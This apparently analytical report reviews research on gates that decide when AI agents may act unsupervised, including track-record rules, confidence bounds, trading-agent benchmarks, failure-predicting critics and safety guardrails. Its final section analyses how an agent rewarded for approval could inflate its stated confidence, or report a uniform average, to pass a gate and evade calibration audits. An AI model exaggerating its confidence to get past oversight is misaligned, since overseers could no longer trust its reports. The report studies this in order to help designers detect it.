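*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* presents the last column as the amount of review needed to earn autonomy, but the column also shows a weakness in the rule. An agent that fails 5% of the time is only just tolerable, and a slightly worse one should not pass, but either will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row because attempts are unlimited. Under the default threshold of ten, an agent that fails a quarter of the time qualifies after an average of 67 reviews. Resetting the count after each failure is therefore another form of checking until the agent passes. A sequential test that keeps the whole record would avoid this problem.

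The bound also applies only to the agent's behavior while people review its actions. Even a small failure rate becomes serious with enough use. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. The software never permits unattended use for 13 types of action, including credential access and destructive commands, no matter how long the agent's clean record is.

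How far a clean record extends to longer tasks depends on whether the agent can keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, where a clean record means that the agent failed every time. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test.

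### Using a confidence bound instead of an average

A gate can account for the size of an agent's record by using a lower confidence bound on its accuracy. Suppose one trading agent has been right 66 times out of 100 and another 1,260 times out of 2,000. The first has the better average, 66% against 63%. But the lower 95% confidence bound is 58% for the first and 61% for the second, so only the second passes a 60% standard.

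*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent to adopt a change it has made to itself only if the lower bound on the improvement exceeds a minimum useful margin. This excludes changes with a large apparent benefit but few tests, and changes with a real benefit that is too small to matter.

The gate uses the upper bound for failures. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents in which a planner, two executors, a verifier and a summariser work in turn. Skipping the verifier or the summariser saves money but can spoil a correct answer. The researchers ran each task in full and again with one step left out, then trained a small model to predict the probability that skipping was safe. A controller skips the step only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

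A threshold is eligible only if it meets three conditions on a separate set of calibration tasks: no skip it allows makes an answer worse, average performance does not fall, and the upper confidence bound on the share of worsened answers is at most 15%. The controller uses the eligible threshold that saves the most. If no threshold is eligible, the controller never skips that step.

The Wilson bound shows how much uncertainty an average conceals. If no answers worsen in 100 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of worsened answers is 3.7% with 95% confidence, and it rises to 5.4% if one answer worsens. In tests with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the controller cut token use by 8.6% to 31.2% and worsened one answer in 1,000 test cases. Overall accuracy on that set of questions stayed at 73%, so an average would have hidden the error.

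The method is less strict than it sounds, however, because its eligibility rule requires only 80% confidence. At that level, five examples without a failure are enough to bring the Wilson bound below 15%. At 95% confidence, the calculation behind the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 45% for the same five examples. The reported calibration sets were larger, with 50 to 150 tasks. The researchers caution that the bound does not account for choosing the best of many thresholds, or for tasks that differ from those used in calibration.

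### Skill and luck in trading agents

Developers often test trading agents on past markets rather than wait two years for live forecasts. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) built the benchmark rta-bench-1 to see whether such tests can distinguish skill from luck. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large American stocks through three periods: the falling market of 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and the rising market of 2026. They made decisions after every fifth trading day and paid realistic costs.

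Returns alone would have been a poor basis for promotion. Based on the models' average results, a gate that required an agent to beat the S&P 500 index fund would have promoted all six in 2022, one in 2020 and none in 2026. In 2022, the models lost less than the index because they held much of their money in cash. Wang therefore measured each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent earned from exposure to the market, small companies, growth shares and recent winners.

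None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That average is much better evidence than the individual results, because the standard error of a typical run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so only a very large advantage would have been detectable in a typical run. With that much noise, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need to trade for about 36 years to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

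Random variation was also large compared with the differences between models. Two runs of the same model in the same market with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

The Sharpe ratio, which divides an agent's average return above cash by the volatility of its returns, was just as uncertain. Among 26 leaderboard entries, the median 95% interval was 3.9 units wide. An agent with a measured ratio of 1, usually considered good, could have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. Narrowing the interval to one unit would take about 15 times as much data.

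Individual decisions provide a larger sample. Wang replaced the stock in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The runs had an average percentile rank of 54 against these random choices, where 50 indicates no skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when chance alone would put four or five in each group. A gate set at the 95th percentile would have promoted the top seven.

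If information from the future leaks into a test, a larger sample won't correct the error and can make a false result look more certain. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade over 444 trades. But many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news was public. When the test used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

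The benchmark results show that a year of good returns is weak evidence of competence. They do not rule out skill in other trading agents, since the models tested had no tools, long-term memory or private data, and three of the six ran with only one random seed.

Published research often relies on evidence of this kind. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies for six threats to their conclusions: the timing of information, what the model remembers about the test period, the choice of assets, trading costs, the selection of favourable settings, and the range of market conditions. No study fully documented any of the first five. The number of studies that met the minimum standard for the sixth is given as four in the review's text but six in its table. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates had no continuous test lasting a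 full year.

None of the studies appears to have corrected for trying several versions of an agent. The FinMem paper, for example, chose its trading agent's risk setting by the return in the test period. It repeated the experiment five times, but repetition measures how much one version's results vary and does not correct for choosing the version that did best.

The review illustrates this with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 versions and, at five runs each, 60 results. Picking the version with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60. A gate should not accept such a backtest as proof of competence without records of the missing details. The review assesses what the studies report, so it does not show that their profits were false.

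### What the two mistakes cost

The usual limits of 5% and 80% are conventions, and a designer can instead set the standard by what each mistake costs. Let G be the gain from promoting a competent agent, L the loss from promoting an incompetent one, and q the probability that the agent is competent, given its record. Promotion is worthwhile on average when

q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (L + G)

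If promoting an incompetent agent does as much harm as holding back a competent one, the gate should open once the agent is more likely competent than not. If it does nine times as much harm, the gate should require a 90% probability of competence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual tasks. It suggests that a medical agent call for help when its estimated chance of success falls below 90%, and that an agent summarising text do so below 50%.

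Promoting a trading agent that exactly breaks even loses nothing on average, so a test designed mainly to exclude such an agent may be too strict. An agent that is right 55% of the time loses as much per trade as one that is right 65% of the time gains, and telling these two apart at the usual error rates takes only about 149 forecasts. The full 583-day test costs the competent agent's owner about 58% of the stake in missed profit.

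The share of candidates that are competent also matters. Suppose one in ten is right 65% of the time and the rest 55%. If promoting a weaker agent is as bad as holding back a competent one, the gate should open when a competent agent would be nine times as likely as a weaker one to produce the record. A competent agent reaches that point after about 107 forecasts on average. If a false promotion is five times as bad, the ratio has to reach 45, which takes about 185 forecasts. Halving the gap in accuracy, to 62.5% and 57.5%, has a much larger effect, raising the average to about 424 even when the two mistakes are equally bad.

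## Does accurate prediction show that an action is worth taking?

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, gains 1 when it is right and loses 3 when it is wrong. Its average result per action is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

With these payoffs, this agent breaks even at 75% accuracy, so the 60% gate from the earlier example would let it lose money.

Setting the standard at each agent's own break-even accuracy solves this problem only if all wins are the same size and all losses are the same size. An agent that is right about nine price moves of 0.5% and wrong about one of 6% is 90% accurate, but it loses 1.5% over the ten trades. Position size matters in the same way, so it is dangerous for agents to borrow as much in volatile markets as in calm ones.

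### From a forecast to a trade

A forecast is worth trading on in a prediction market only if it is more accurate than the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the event has a 90% chance and the contract costs 95 cents, the buyer will be right nine times out of ten but still lose an average of 5 cents per contract.

*Beyond Forecasting* measures how much the result depends on the rule that turns forecasts into bets. In its trading agent, Raven-Agent, a language model estimates probabilities, and separate, fixed software chooses the bets and their sizes. The researchers took forecasts that Raven-Agent had made while trading on the prediction market Polymarket and replayed them under five rules, keeping the markets, prices and probabilities the same.

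| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that beat the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| More money where the forecast beat the price by more | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10, only if the forecast beat the price by over five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
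| The same 42 trades with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would have scored. The forecasts behind the trades that passed the checks scored 0.258, which is also worse than 0.25. A gate based on the Brier score would therefore have blocked the one rule that made money. The worst rule bet the most when the agent disagreed most with the market, and some of those forecasts were confidently wrong.

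Raven-Agent's checks reject a trade if the price data is old, the model's confidence is low, the market is too thin or too much money already depends on the same event. The software ranks the remaining trades by expected return per month. It therefore prefers an expected 20% in ten days to an expected 40% in a hundred. It then sets the stake at a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula, which maximises long-run growth if the probabilities are correct:

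stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × available money

In one case, a contract on oil staying below $100 until the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and the agent gave that outcome an 82% chance. The full Kelly formula gives a stake of 72.5% of the money, and a quarter of that is 18.1%. Staking only a quarter of the Kelly amount allows for errors in the agent's probability, and fixed limits on each trade, each event and the whole portfolio can reduce the stake further.

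The profit is weak evidence for this rule. It comes from 42 trades, some of which were still open when the researchers valued them. The interval was also calculated as if the trades were independent, although several rested on the same view that dramatic events were overpriced. Adding 90 trades from an earlier version and staking $10 on each gave a return of 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The large loss under the second rule is clearer evidence that the same forecasts can lead to very different results.

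*Beyond Forecasting* cites work by Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) in which training made an agent's forecasts more accurate but its returns worse. The most accurate version lost 14.8%.

A correct judgement can also come too late. In the share-trading benchmark described earlier, Wang found that agents chose the right kind of news but acted after the opportunity to profit had passed. They bought the shares with the best news, but their news scores did not predict returns. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than every agent.

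### Better predictions without better actions

An agent's predictions may also have little influence on what it does. Several recent methods train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after an action, on the assumption that this will help them choose better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*

The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on steps recorded in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One copy earned rewards for predictions that resembled the true next observation. A second earned them for predictions that resembled an observation from an unrelated step, so it learned false consequences. A third received rewards at random. They then tested each copy's predictions on 1,200 new steps and gave it 64 attempts at every task. In the version reported below,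 the prompt listed the available actions at each step.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| False observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on false observations made much worse predictions than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often as that model did. Its improvement was 89% as large as the improvement from training on true observations. A gate based on prediction accuracy would have ranked this copy last of the four, although it was second best at completing tasks in one attempt.

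True observations gave a small advantage in that test, but the advantage disappeared when the prompt no longer listed the available actions. Single-attempt success was then 9.0% with true observations, 14.5% with false ones and 14.3% with random rewards. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, true observations raised prediction accuracy to 72%, compared with 10% for false ones, but single-attempt success was only 1.7% with true observations and 1.1% with false ones.

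The training seems to have helped mainly by changing how the agents searched for an action. All the trained copies compared alternatives more often, and the share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 25% to 2–3%. In one task, the copy trained on false observations wrote that a microwave would not heat an apple, but it tried the microwave anyway and the apple heated.

These results may not extend to stronger models. The untrained model carried out no action in 63% of its steps, often because it wrote an invalid command, so almost any training that encouraged more careful output could help. The success of a model that rarely makes such mistakes may depend more on its predictions. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's success cannot be inferred from its prediction accuracy, even when both improve during the same training.

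### Predicting a failure and preventing it

A gate can also rely on a separate model that predicts when the agent is about to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to estimate, after each of the agent's steps, the probability that the whole task would fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, much better than most agents achieve when judging themselves.

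If the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per task. It either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with and without a correction to the critic's probabilities, which gave four versions.

None of the versions improved any of the three agents on 100 questions that required several steps of research. The best version reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 54.7%, and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%. On 202 household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed, the best version raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The other two agents gained about one percentage point or less. Each result averages only two or three runs, so the small gains are uncertain, but MiniMax's loss is far too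 large to be chance.

The effect depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial with 50 household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold failure rate is therefore 82%, and the formula predicts that interventions would raise Qwen's success rate by 4.5 percentage points. If an agent with the same r and d failed only half its tasks, interventions would lower its success rate by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before using a critic. The estimate of d is rough because Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in a typical run.

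The critic predicted whether a task would fail, but not whether interrupting it would help. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in attempts that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on the research questions. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished attempts would have added 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have given the right answer immediately. Instead, it often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search.

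These tests count only completed tasks, so they give no credit for preventing damage. Blocking can be worthwhile even if it never rescues a task. Consider again the agent that is right 70% of the time, gains 1 and loses 3. A critic that blocked 80% of its wrong actions and 20% of its right ones would change its average result from −0.2 to

0.56 × 1 − 0.06 × 3 = 0.38

This assumes that a blocked action costs nothing and that the agent does not respond by doing something worse.

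Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety as well as task completion in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In their experiments, a language model predicted the consequences of an agent's proposed action. Agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could choose to consult, or with a gate that sent risky actions back for revision. The scores below are for digital office tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

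| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional predictions | Safety, gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents on the office tasks, while optional predictions made two of them less safe. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that agents do not always act on what they believe. The gate did less well on simulated household tasks, where the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. Agents used about six times as many tokens with the gate as they did without predictions on the office tasks, and about three times as many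 on the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering the gate's output to Qwen. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Inverting the predictions raised safety to 90.1 and reduced completion to 13.7, probably because most proposed actions are safe and the inverted predictions blocked most of the work. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a gate identifies dangerous actions.

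In another test, the gate received the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment instead of predictions. It then had reliable information about each action's immediate consequences, but the safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions. An action can be harmless by itself and still lead to a violation several steps later. The predictions were much less reliable over these longer periods, and overall accuracy often hid the problem. If one action in ten is risky, a model that labels every action safe is 90% accurate but detects none of the risks.

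### Comparing an action with its alternative

A decision gate needs to compare an action with what would happen if it stayed shut. It also needs to know whether its evidence is good enough to trust that comparison. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, combine these requirements in one rule:

T = S − B − ξ

S is the predicted advantage of the proposed action over a reference behaviour, which serves as the fallback. B is an upper bound on how far errors in the agent's model of the world could distort that advantage. ξ bounds the error from estimating the advantage with a limited number of simulations. The agent takes the action only if T is positive.

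Suppose the trade from the start of this section gains 1 if the agent is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and the fallback is not to trade. If the agent estimates its chance of being right as p, the predicted advantage is

S = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

Suppose too that testing has shown that the agent's probabilities are off by at most five percentage points. Each point of error changes S by 0.04, so B is 0.20. Let ξ be 0.05.

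| Estimated chance of being right | S | B | ξ | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Trade |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Do not trade yet |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.45 | Do not trade |

The trade at 80% looks profitable, but the possible errors are large enough to turn it into a loss. Under the rule, the agent's model is worth testing further in such cases. If the tests show that the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 2.5 points, B falls to 0.10 and T rises to 0.05, so the trade can go ahead. Testing will not help the trade at 70%, because its predicted advantage is already negative.

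This rule does not require the agent's predictions to be accurate in general. When two options are close, a small error can reverse the choice. If the fallback succeeds 50% of the time and the proposed action 49%, a model that estimates 51% for the action is off by only two points but ranks the worse option higher. Even a large error can be harmless if it concerns something that does not affect the outcome. For example, a model that always mispredicted tomorrow's trading volume but was right about the price would never predict the whole state of the market correctly, but an agent using it could still choose every trade correctly.

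The same model can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose the fallback succeeds 25% of the time, one alternative succeeds 75% of the time, and another succeeds somewhere between 20% and 30% of the time. The evidence supports switching to the first alternative but not to the second. A gate that approved the model for all decisions based on its track record would treat both switches the same way.

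#### What the guarantee covers

Zhu and colleagues describe how to set the error bound B from past cases in which the true error is known. For each past case, the gate makes a rough prediction of the error and subtracts it from the true error. To allow a 5% chance that the error in a new case exceeds B, a gate with 99 past cases adds the 95th smallest of these differences to the error predicted for the new case. With fewer than 19 past cases, the method gives no finite bound at the 5% level, so the gate never opens.

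If B fails at most 5% of the time and ξ at most 1%, the chance that the gate approves an action no better than the fallback is at most 6%. That 6% is a share of all proposals, including those the gate rejects. If the gate approves one proposal in ten, up to 60% of the approved actions could be no better than the fallback. A designer who wants to limit the share of such actions among those approved needs a stronger guarantee.

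The method also assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. This assumption fails if the past cases come from a calm market and the new one comes from a crash. It also fails if the agent starts proposing a different kind of trade, because the past cases no longer represent its decisions.

A second version of the method uses real tests of every action in every state of a small, unchanging world. If its bounds hold everywhere, an agent that follows the gate will do at least as well on average as one that always uses the fallback, even if it replans after every step, though individual attempts can still go worse. If the world might change, this version still works as long as the designer knows how large the change could be and widens the error bound to match. Without such a limit, or for a new task, it requires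 new evidence, which the agent may have to act to collect.

#### What the evidence costs

Close decisions require much more evidence than clear ones. Suppose the fallback succeeds half the time, and the proposed action succeeds either γ more often or γ less often. To approve the good version at least 95% of the time and the bad one at most 5% of the time, any test needs at least

n ≥ 2.65 / (16γ²)

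real observations. That is 17 if the action's success rate is either 60% or 40%, but about 1,660 if it is either 51% or 49%. This is the same inverse-square relationship that makes track-record gates slow. In simulations with margins from 0.02 to 0.20, Zhu and colleagues found that the evidence needed grew with the margin to the power of −2.014, close to the theoretical −2.

Several decisions can share some of the same testing. In one simulation, a single set of tests used 664 real observations to support 200 later decisions, while testing again for each decision used 350,400. Part of the difference arose because each of the 200 separate tests had to meet a much stricter error limit to keep the overall chance of a false promotion below 5%. Sharing also works only while the world stays the same.

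#### Does the gate work in practice?

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on 240 simulated worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. They compared it with a policy that accepted every change with a positive predicted advantage. Over 11,520 requests, the gate reduced harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30%, or from about 590 to 35, and the changes it approved still improved results overall. But when there was little evidence, the strictest version of the gate sometimes approved no changes.

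They also used a looser version with language-model agents on three benchmarks for calling software tools. For each request, a world model proposed a revision to the agent's action, and the gate accepted or rejected it.

| Agent | Average success without revisions | Accepting every revision | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 50.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 50.7% | 92.0% |

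Accepting every revision made both agents worse, while the gate made them much better. For Llama, a simpler rule that accepted any revision with a positive predicted advantage averaged 84.6%, so allowing for uncertainty added about seven points. On one benchmark, Llama succeeded on 65% of requests without revisions, 67% with all of them, and 98.6% with the gate, so the gate must have chosen almost perfectly between accepting and rejecting revisions. The researchers set the error bound using a fifth of the requests from each benchmark, so the results do not show how well the gate would work on unfamiliar tasks.

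### Adjusting caution after losses

A gate can do without a trustworthy estimate of each action's value if it responds to losses as they occur. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, control a single setting, λ (lambda), that makes an agent bolder as it rises and more cautious as it falls. After each decision, the software updates it:

new λ = λ + η × (ε − loss)

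The loss lies between 0 and 1, ε is the highest acceptable average loss, and η determines how much λ changes in response to each loss. Suppose ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A decision without a loss raises λ by 0.005, while one with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.095. The agent then needs 19 decisions without a loss to become as bold as it was before that loss.

The average loss over the first t decisions is at most

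ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K] / t

Here λ₁ is the starting value, λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to keep the average loss within ε, and K is the number of steps that setting may need to take effect. If the agent starts 0.5 above the safe setting and K is 1, the limit is 0.11 after 100 decisions and 0.056 after 1,000.

This guarantee holds however the data arise, even if conditions change suddenly or an opponent chooses the outcomes to hurt the agent. But the agent must observe its loss after each decision, and a safe setting must exist. A trading agent can stay out of the market, but the power-grid agent mentioned earlier may have no safe setting.

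Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated trader that made hourly decisions for five years, in 100 runs. Each hour, the trader received a forecast of the share's return and drew a range around it. It bought the share if the whole range was above zero, bet against it if the whole range was below zero, and otherwise did nothing. A higher λ made the range narrower, so the trader acted more often.

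The limit on losses was 25% a year. This figure is the sum of the losing trades, without subtracting the profitable ones, so it does not mean that the account could fall by 25%. At the simulated volatility, a trader that acted every hour would accumulate losses of roughly 300% a year by this measure, so staying within the limit means trading in less than a tenth of the hours.

The researchers compared good forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.1 with the actual returns, and bad ones, with a correlation of −0.05. The method stayed within the loss limit in both cases. With good forecasts, it earned more than every alternative except a trader that acted on every forecast, which exceeded the limit. Another method calibrated the forecast range to contain the actual return 90% of the time. It traded so rarely that its losses were far below the limit its owner had set, but it missed much of the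 available profit.

With bad forecasts, the method's losses rose to the limit, ε, and stayed there, because the update rule makes the agent bolder whenever its losses are below ε. The rule does this even if the forecasts are worthless, so it does not test whether the agent is competent. Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee of profit.

The simulation also left out trading costs. Even if the trader acted only on the strongest twelfth of the good forecasts, it would lose money, because its average gain of about 0.1% per trade is less than the 0.2% round-trip cost used earlier in this report. A designer could include trading costs in the loss that the software tracks. The agent would then trade less, but it would still need forecasts good enough to cover those costs.

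The guarantee limits only the average loss, so it allows a severe loss followed by a long period of caution. In another test, Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowd recorded on video. The robot hit a pedestrian at the slowest of four reaction speeds (η) and crossed safely at the other three. If a harm must not happen even once, a gate needs a fixed limit on the action itself as well as a limit on average losses.

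## Can an agent pass the gate without being competent?

A gate that relies on stated confidence or past results gives an agent an incentive to influence them. Models overestimate their chances of success even when doing so brings no reward, as the evidence on programming agents showed. If a high estimate also gives the agent permission to act, and training rewards it for acting, then training indirectly rewards overestimation.

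### How a reward for acting spoils honest reports

The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma, a result that Lovén and colleagues published in May 2026, concerns an agent whose reward combines a calibration score with a bonus for approved actions. With the Brier score, and leaving out a term that the agent's report cannot change, the agent's average payoff is

payoff = −w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

Here p is the true chance of success, which the agent knows, and R is the reward for the task. As before, r is the reported confidence and q(r) is the chance of approval. The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and approved action count. Without the second term, the agent does best by reporting r = p.

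Suppose the true chance is 0.6, the gate opens at 0.8, and w_C is 1. If the agent reports honestly, it receives no penalty, but the gate blocks the action, so the payoff is 0. If it reports 0.8, it receives a calibration penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and gains the stake, w_A × R. The agent therefore benefits from inflating its report when the stake exceeds 0.04. It reports exactly 0.8, because a higher number would increase the penalty and gain nothing.

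The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so actions just below the standard get through most easily. An action with a true chance of 0.7 needs a stake above 0.01 to get through, while one with a true chance of 0.3 needs a stake above 0.25.

A gradual gate has the same problem. The lemma behind the trilemma shows that, for small stakes, the agent exaggerates its confidence by about w_A × R / (2w_C) times the slope of the approval curve. If each extra point of reported confidence raises the chance of approval by two points, a stake of 0.04 produces an exaggeration of about four points. Honest reporting is always the agent's best choice only if the chance of approval does not depend on the report, but such a gate cannot use the report to screen agents.

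This also limits what calibration training can achieve. Hathidara's household agents earned a reward for stating their confidence honestly, and their statements had no effect on what they could do. The same reward would stop favouring honesty if those statements also determined whether the agents passed the gate.

A designer can look for exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. Lovén and colleagues give a bound under which 150 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 20 points with a 5% chance of error in either direction, while an exaggeration of five points takes up to 2,400.

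A designer who knows the stake can also allow for exaggeration by raising the threshold to the true standard plus √(w_A × R / w_C). With a standard of 0.8 and a stake of 0.01, the threshold is 0.9. An agent whose true chance is at least 0.8 will then report 0.9 or more, while a weaker one would lose more by exaggerating that much than it would gain by acting. The gate admits exactly the right actions, even though many of the reports are false.

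This works only while the stake is small and the same for every task. At a stake of 0.04 the threshold reaches 100%, and above that no threshold is high enough. With a stake of 0.09, the agent would claim certainty about any action with a true chance of 0.7 or more.

### Three aims that conflict

The trilemma is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and receive approval if the most useful action sometimes falls below the gate's standard. For example, if that action has a 60% chance of success and the gate requires 80%, an agent that proposes it and reports honestly will be refused.

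With a fixed threshold, the agent can achieve any two of three aims by giving up the third: reporting honestly, acting every time, and choosing the best action. If it reports honestly on the best action, it has to accept refusals. It can avoid them by exaggerating, or by choosing a safer action that honestly meets the standard, such as repairing one function instead of reorganising a whole program.

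The gate is meant to refuse agents that haven't shown competence, so it isn't a design failure when an agent accepts a refusal. The problem is the bonus for approval, which can reward an agent more for exaggerating than for being honest. Removing the calibration score would make this worse, because the score limits how far an agent exaggerates, even though it doesn't remove the incentive. Lovén and colleagues point out that ordinary training on human preferences has no such score, so nothing in the reward limits exaggeration.

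The result also depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which each report must equal the true chance of success in that case. Ordinary calibration only requires a report to match the average success rate across all cases that receive it, so an agent can achieve it by giving easier and harder tasks the same report. Suppose half its tasks have a 65% chance of success and the other half 95%. If it reports 80% every time, it succeeds 80% of the time and is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. A gate that requires 80% then approves every task, including those with a 65% chance.

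An agent with an incentive to pass the gate could report its average success rate as its confidence on every task. A standard calibration audit would not catch this, because the reported confidence would match the overall success rate. To detect it, an audit needs an independent estimate of which tasks are harder, for example from repeated attempts at each one.

### Testing the incentive to exaggerate

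Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task. The researchers calculated the confidence of each answer from the probabilities the model gave its words. A program that knew which answers were correct then picked the one with the highest payoff. The researchers varied the number of answers, the size of the approval bonus, the threshold and the random seed, for a total of 540 configurations.

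Without a bonus for approval, choosing the best of 32 answers roughly halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus four times the calibration weight, the score was 41% worse than with no bonus. The bonus also made the chosen answers cluster just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the answers chosen with a bonus had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single answers. These two percentages cover only tasks that the model normally got right less than 70% of the time. Two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, showed the same pattern.

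These results mostly confirm the arithmetic of the payoff. The program, not the model, maximised the bonus, and the model never learned to exaggerate. The experiment also didn't use the confidence that the model stated in words. An earlier version did, but the model stated 100% confidence for 93% of the chosen answers and 95% for the rest, which left almost no variation to analyse.

It is therefore still unclear whether agents learn to exaggerate during training, and the theory gives a reason why some might not. When the threshold is fixed, an exaggeration too small to reach it leaves the agent worse off. An agent that tries only small changes to honest reports during training may never discover that a larger exaggeration would benefit it, but it can discover this if its reports vary randomly enough.

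### Forecasts that drive decisions

Economists and computer scientists had already studied experts whose forecasts determine what someone else does. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that ordinary scoring rules can fail in this setting. It illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy.

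The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever investment it makes. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert falsely says wind cannot succeed, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

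The expert can profit from this lie because the company never observes the outcome of the option it rejects. Chen and colleagues show that the company can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the expert's score by that chance. If the company picks solar 10% of the time, it multiplies the score for solar by ten, so on average the expert earns as much from an accurate solar forecast as if the company always tested it. The company must therefore sometimes choose an option it believes to be worse. It can do this as rarely as it likes, but if it chooses an option 1% of the time, it must multiply that option's score by 100, which makes payments erratic.

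Share-price forecasts avoid this problem because their outcomes are always visible, but the agent is still rewarded for acting. Lovén and colleagues point out that random decisions cannot fix their case in the same way, because part of the agent's reward comes from the action itself. The designer can rescale the score but not that part of the reward.

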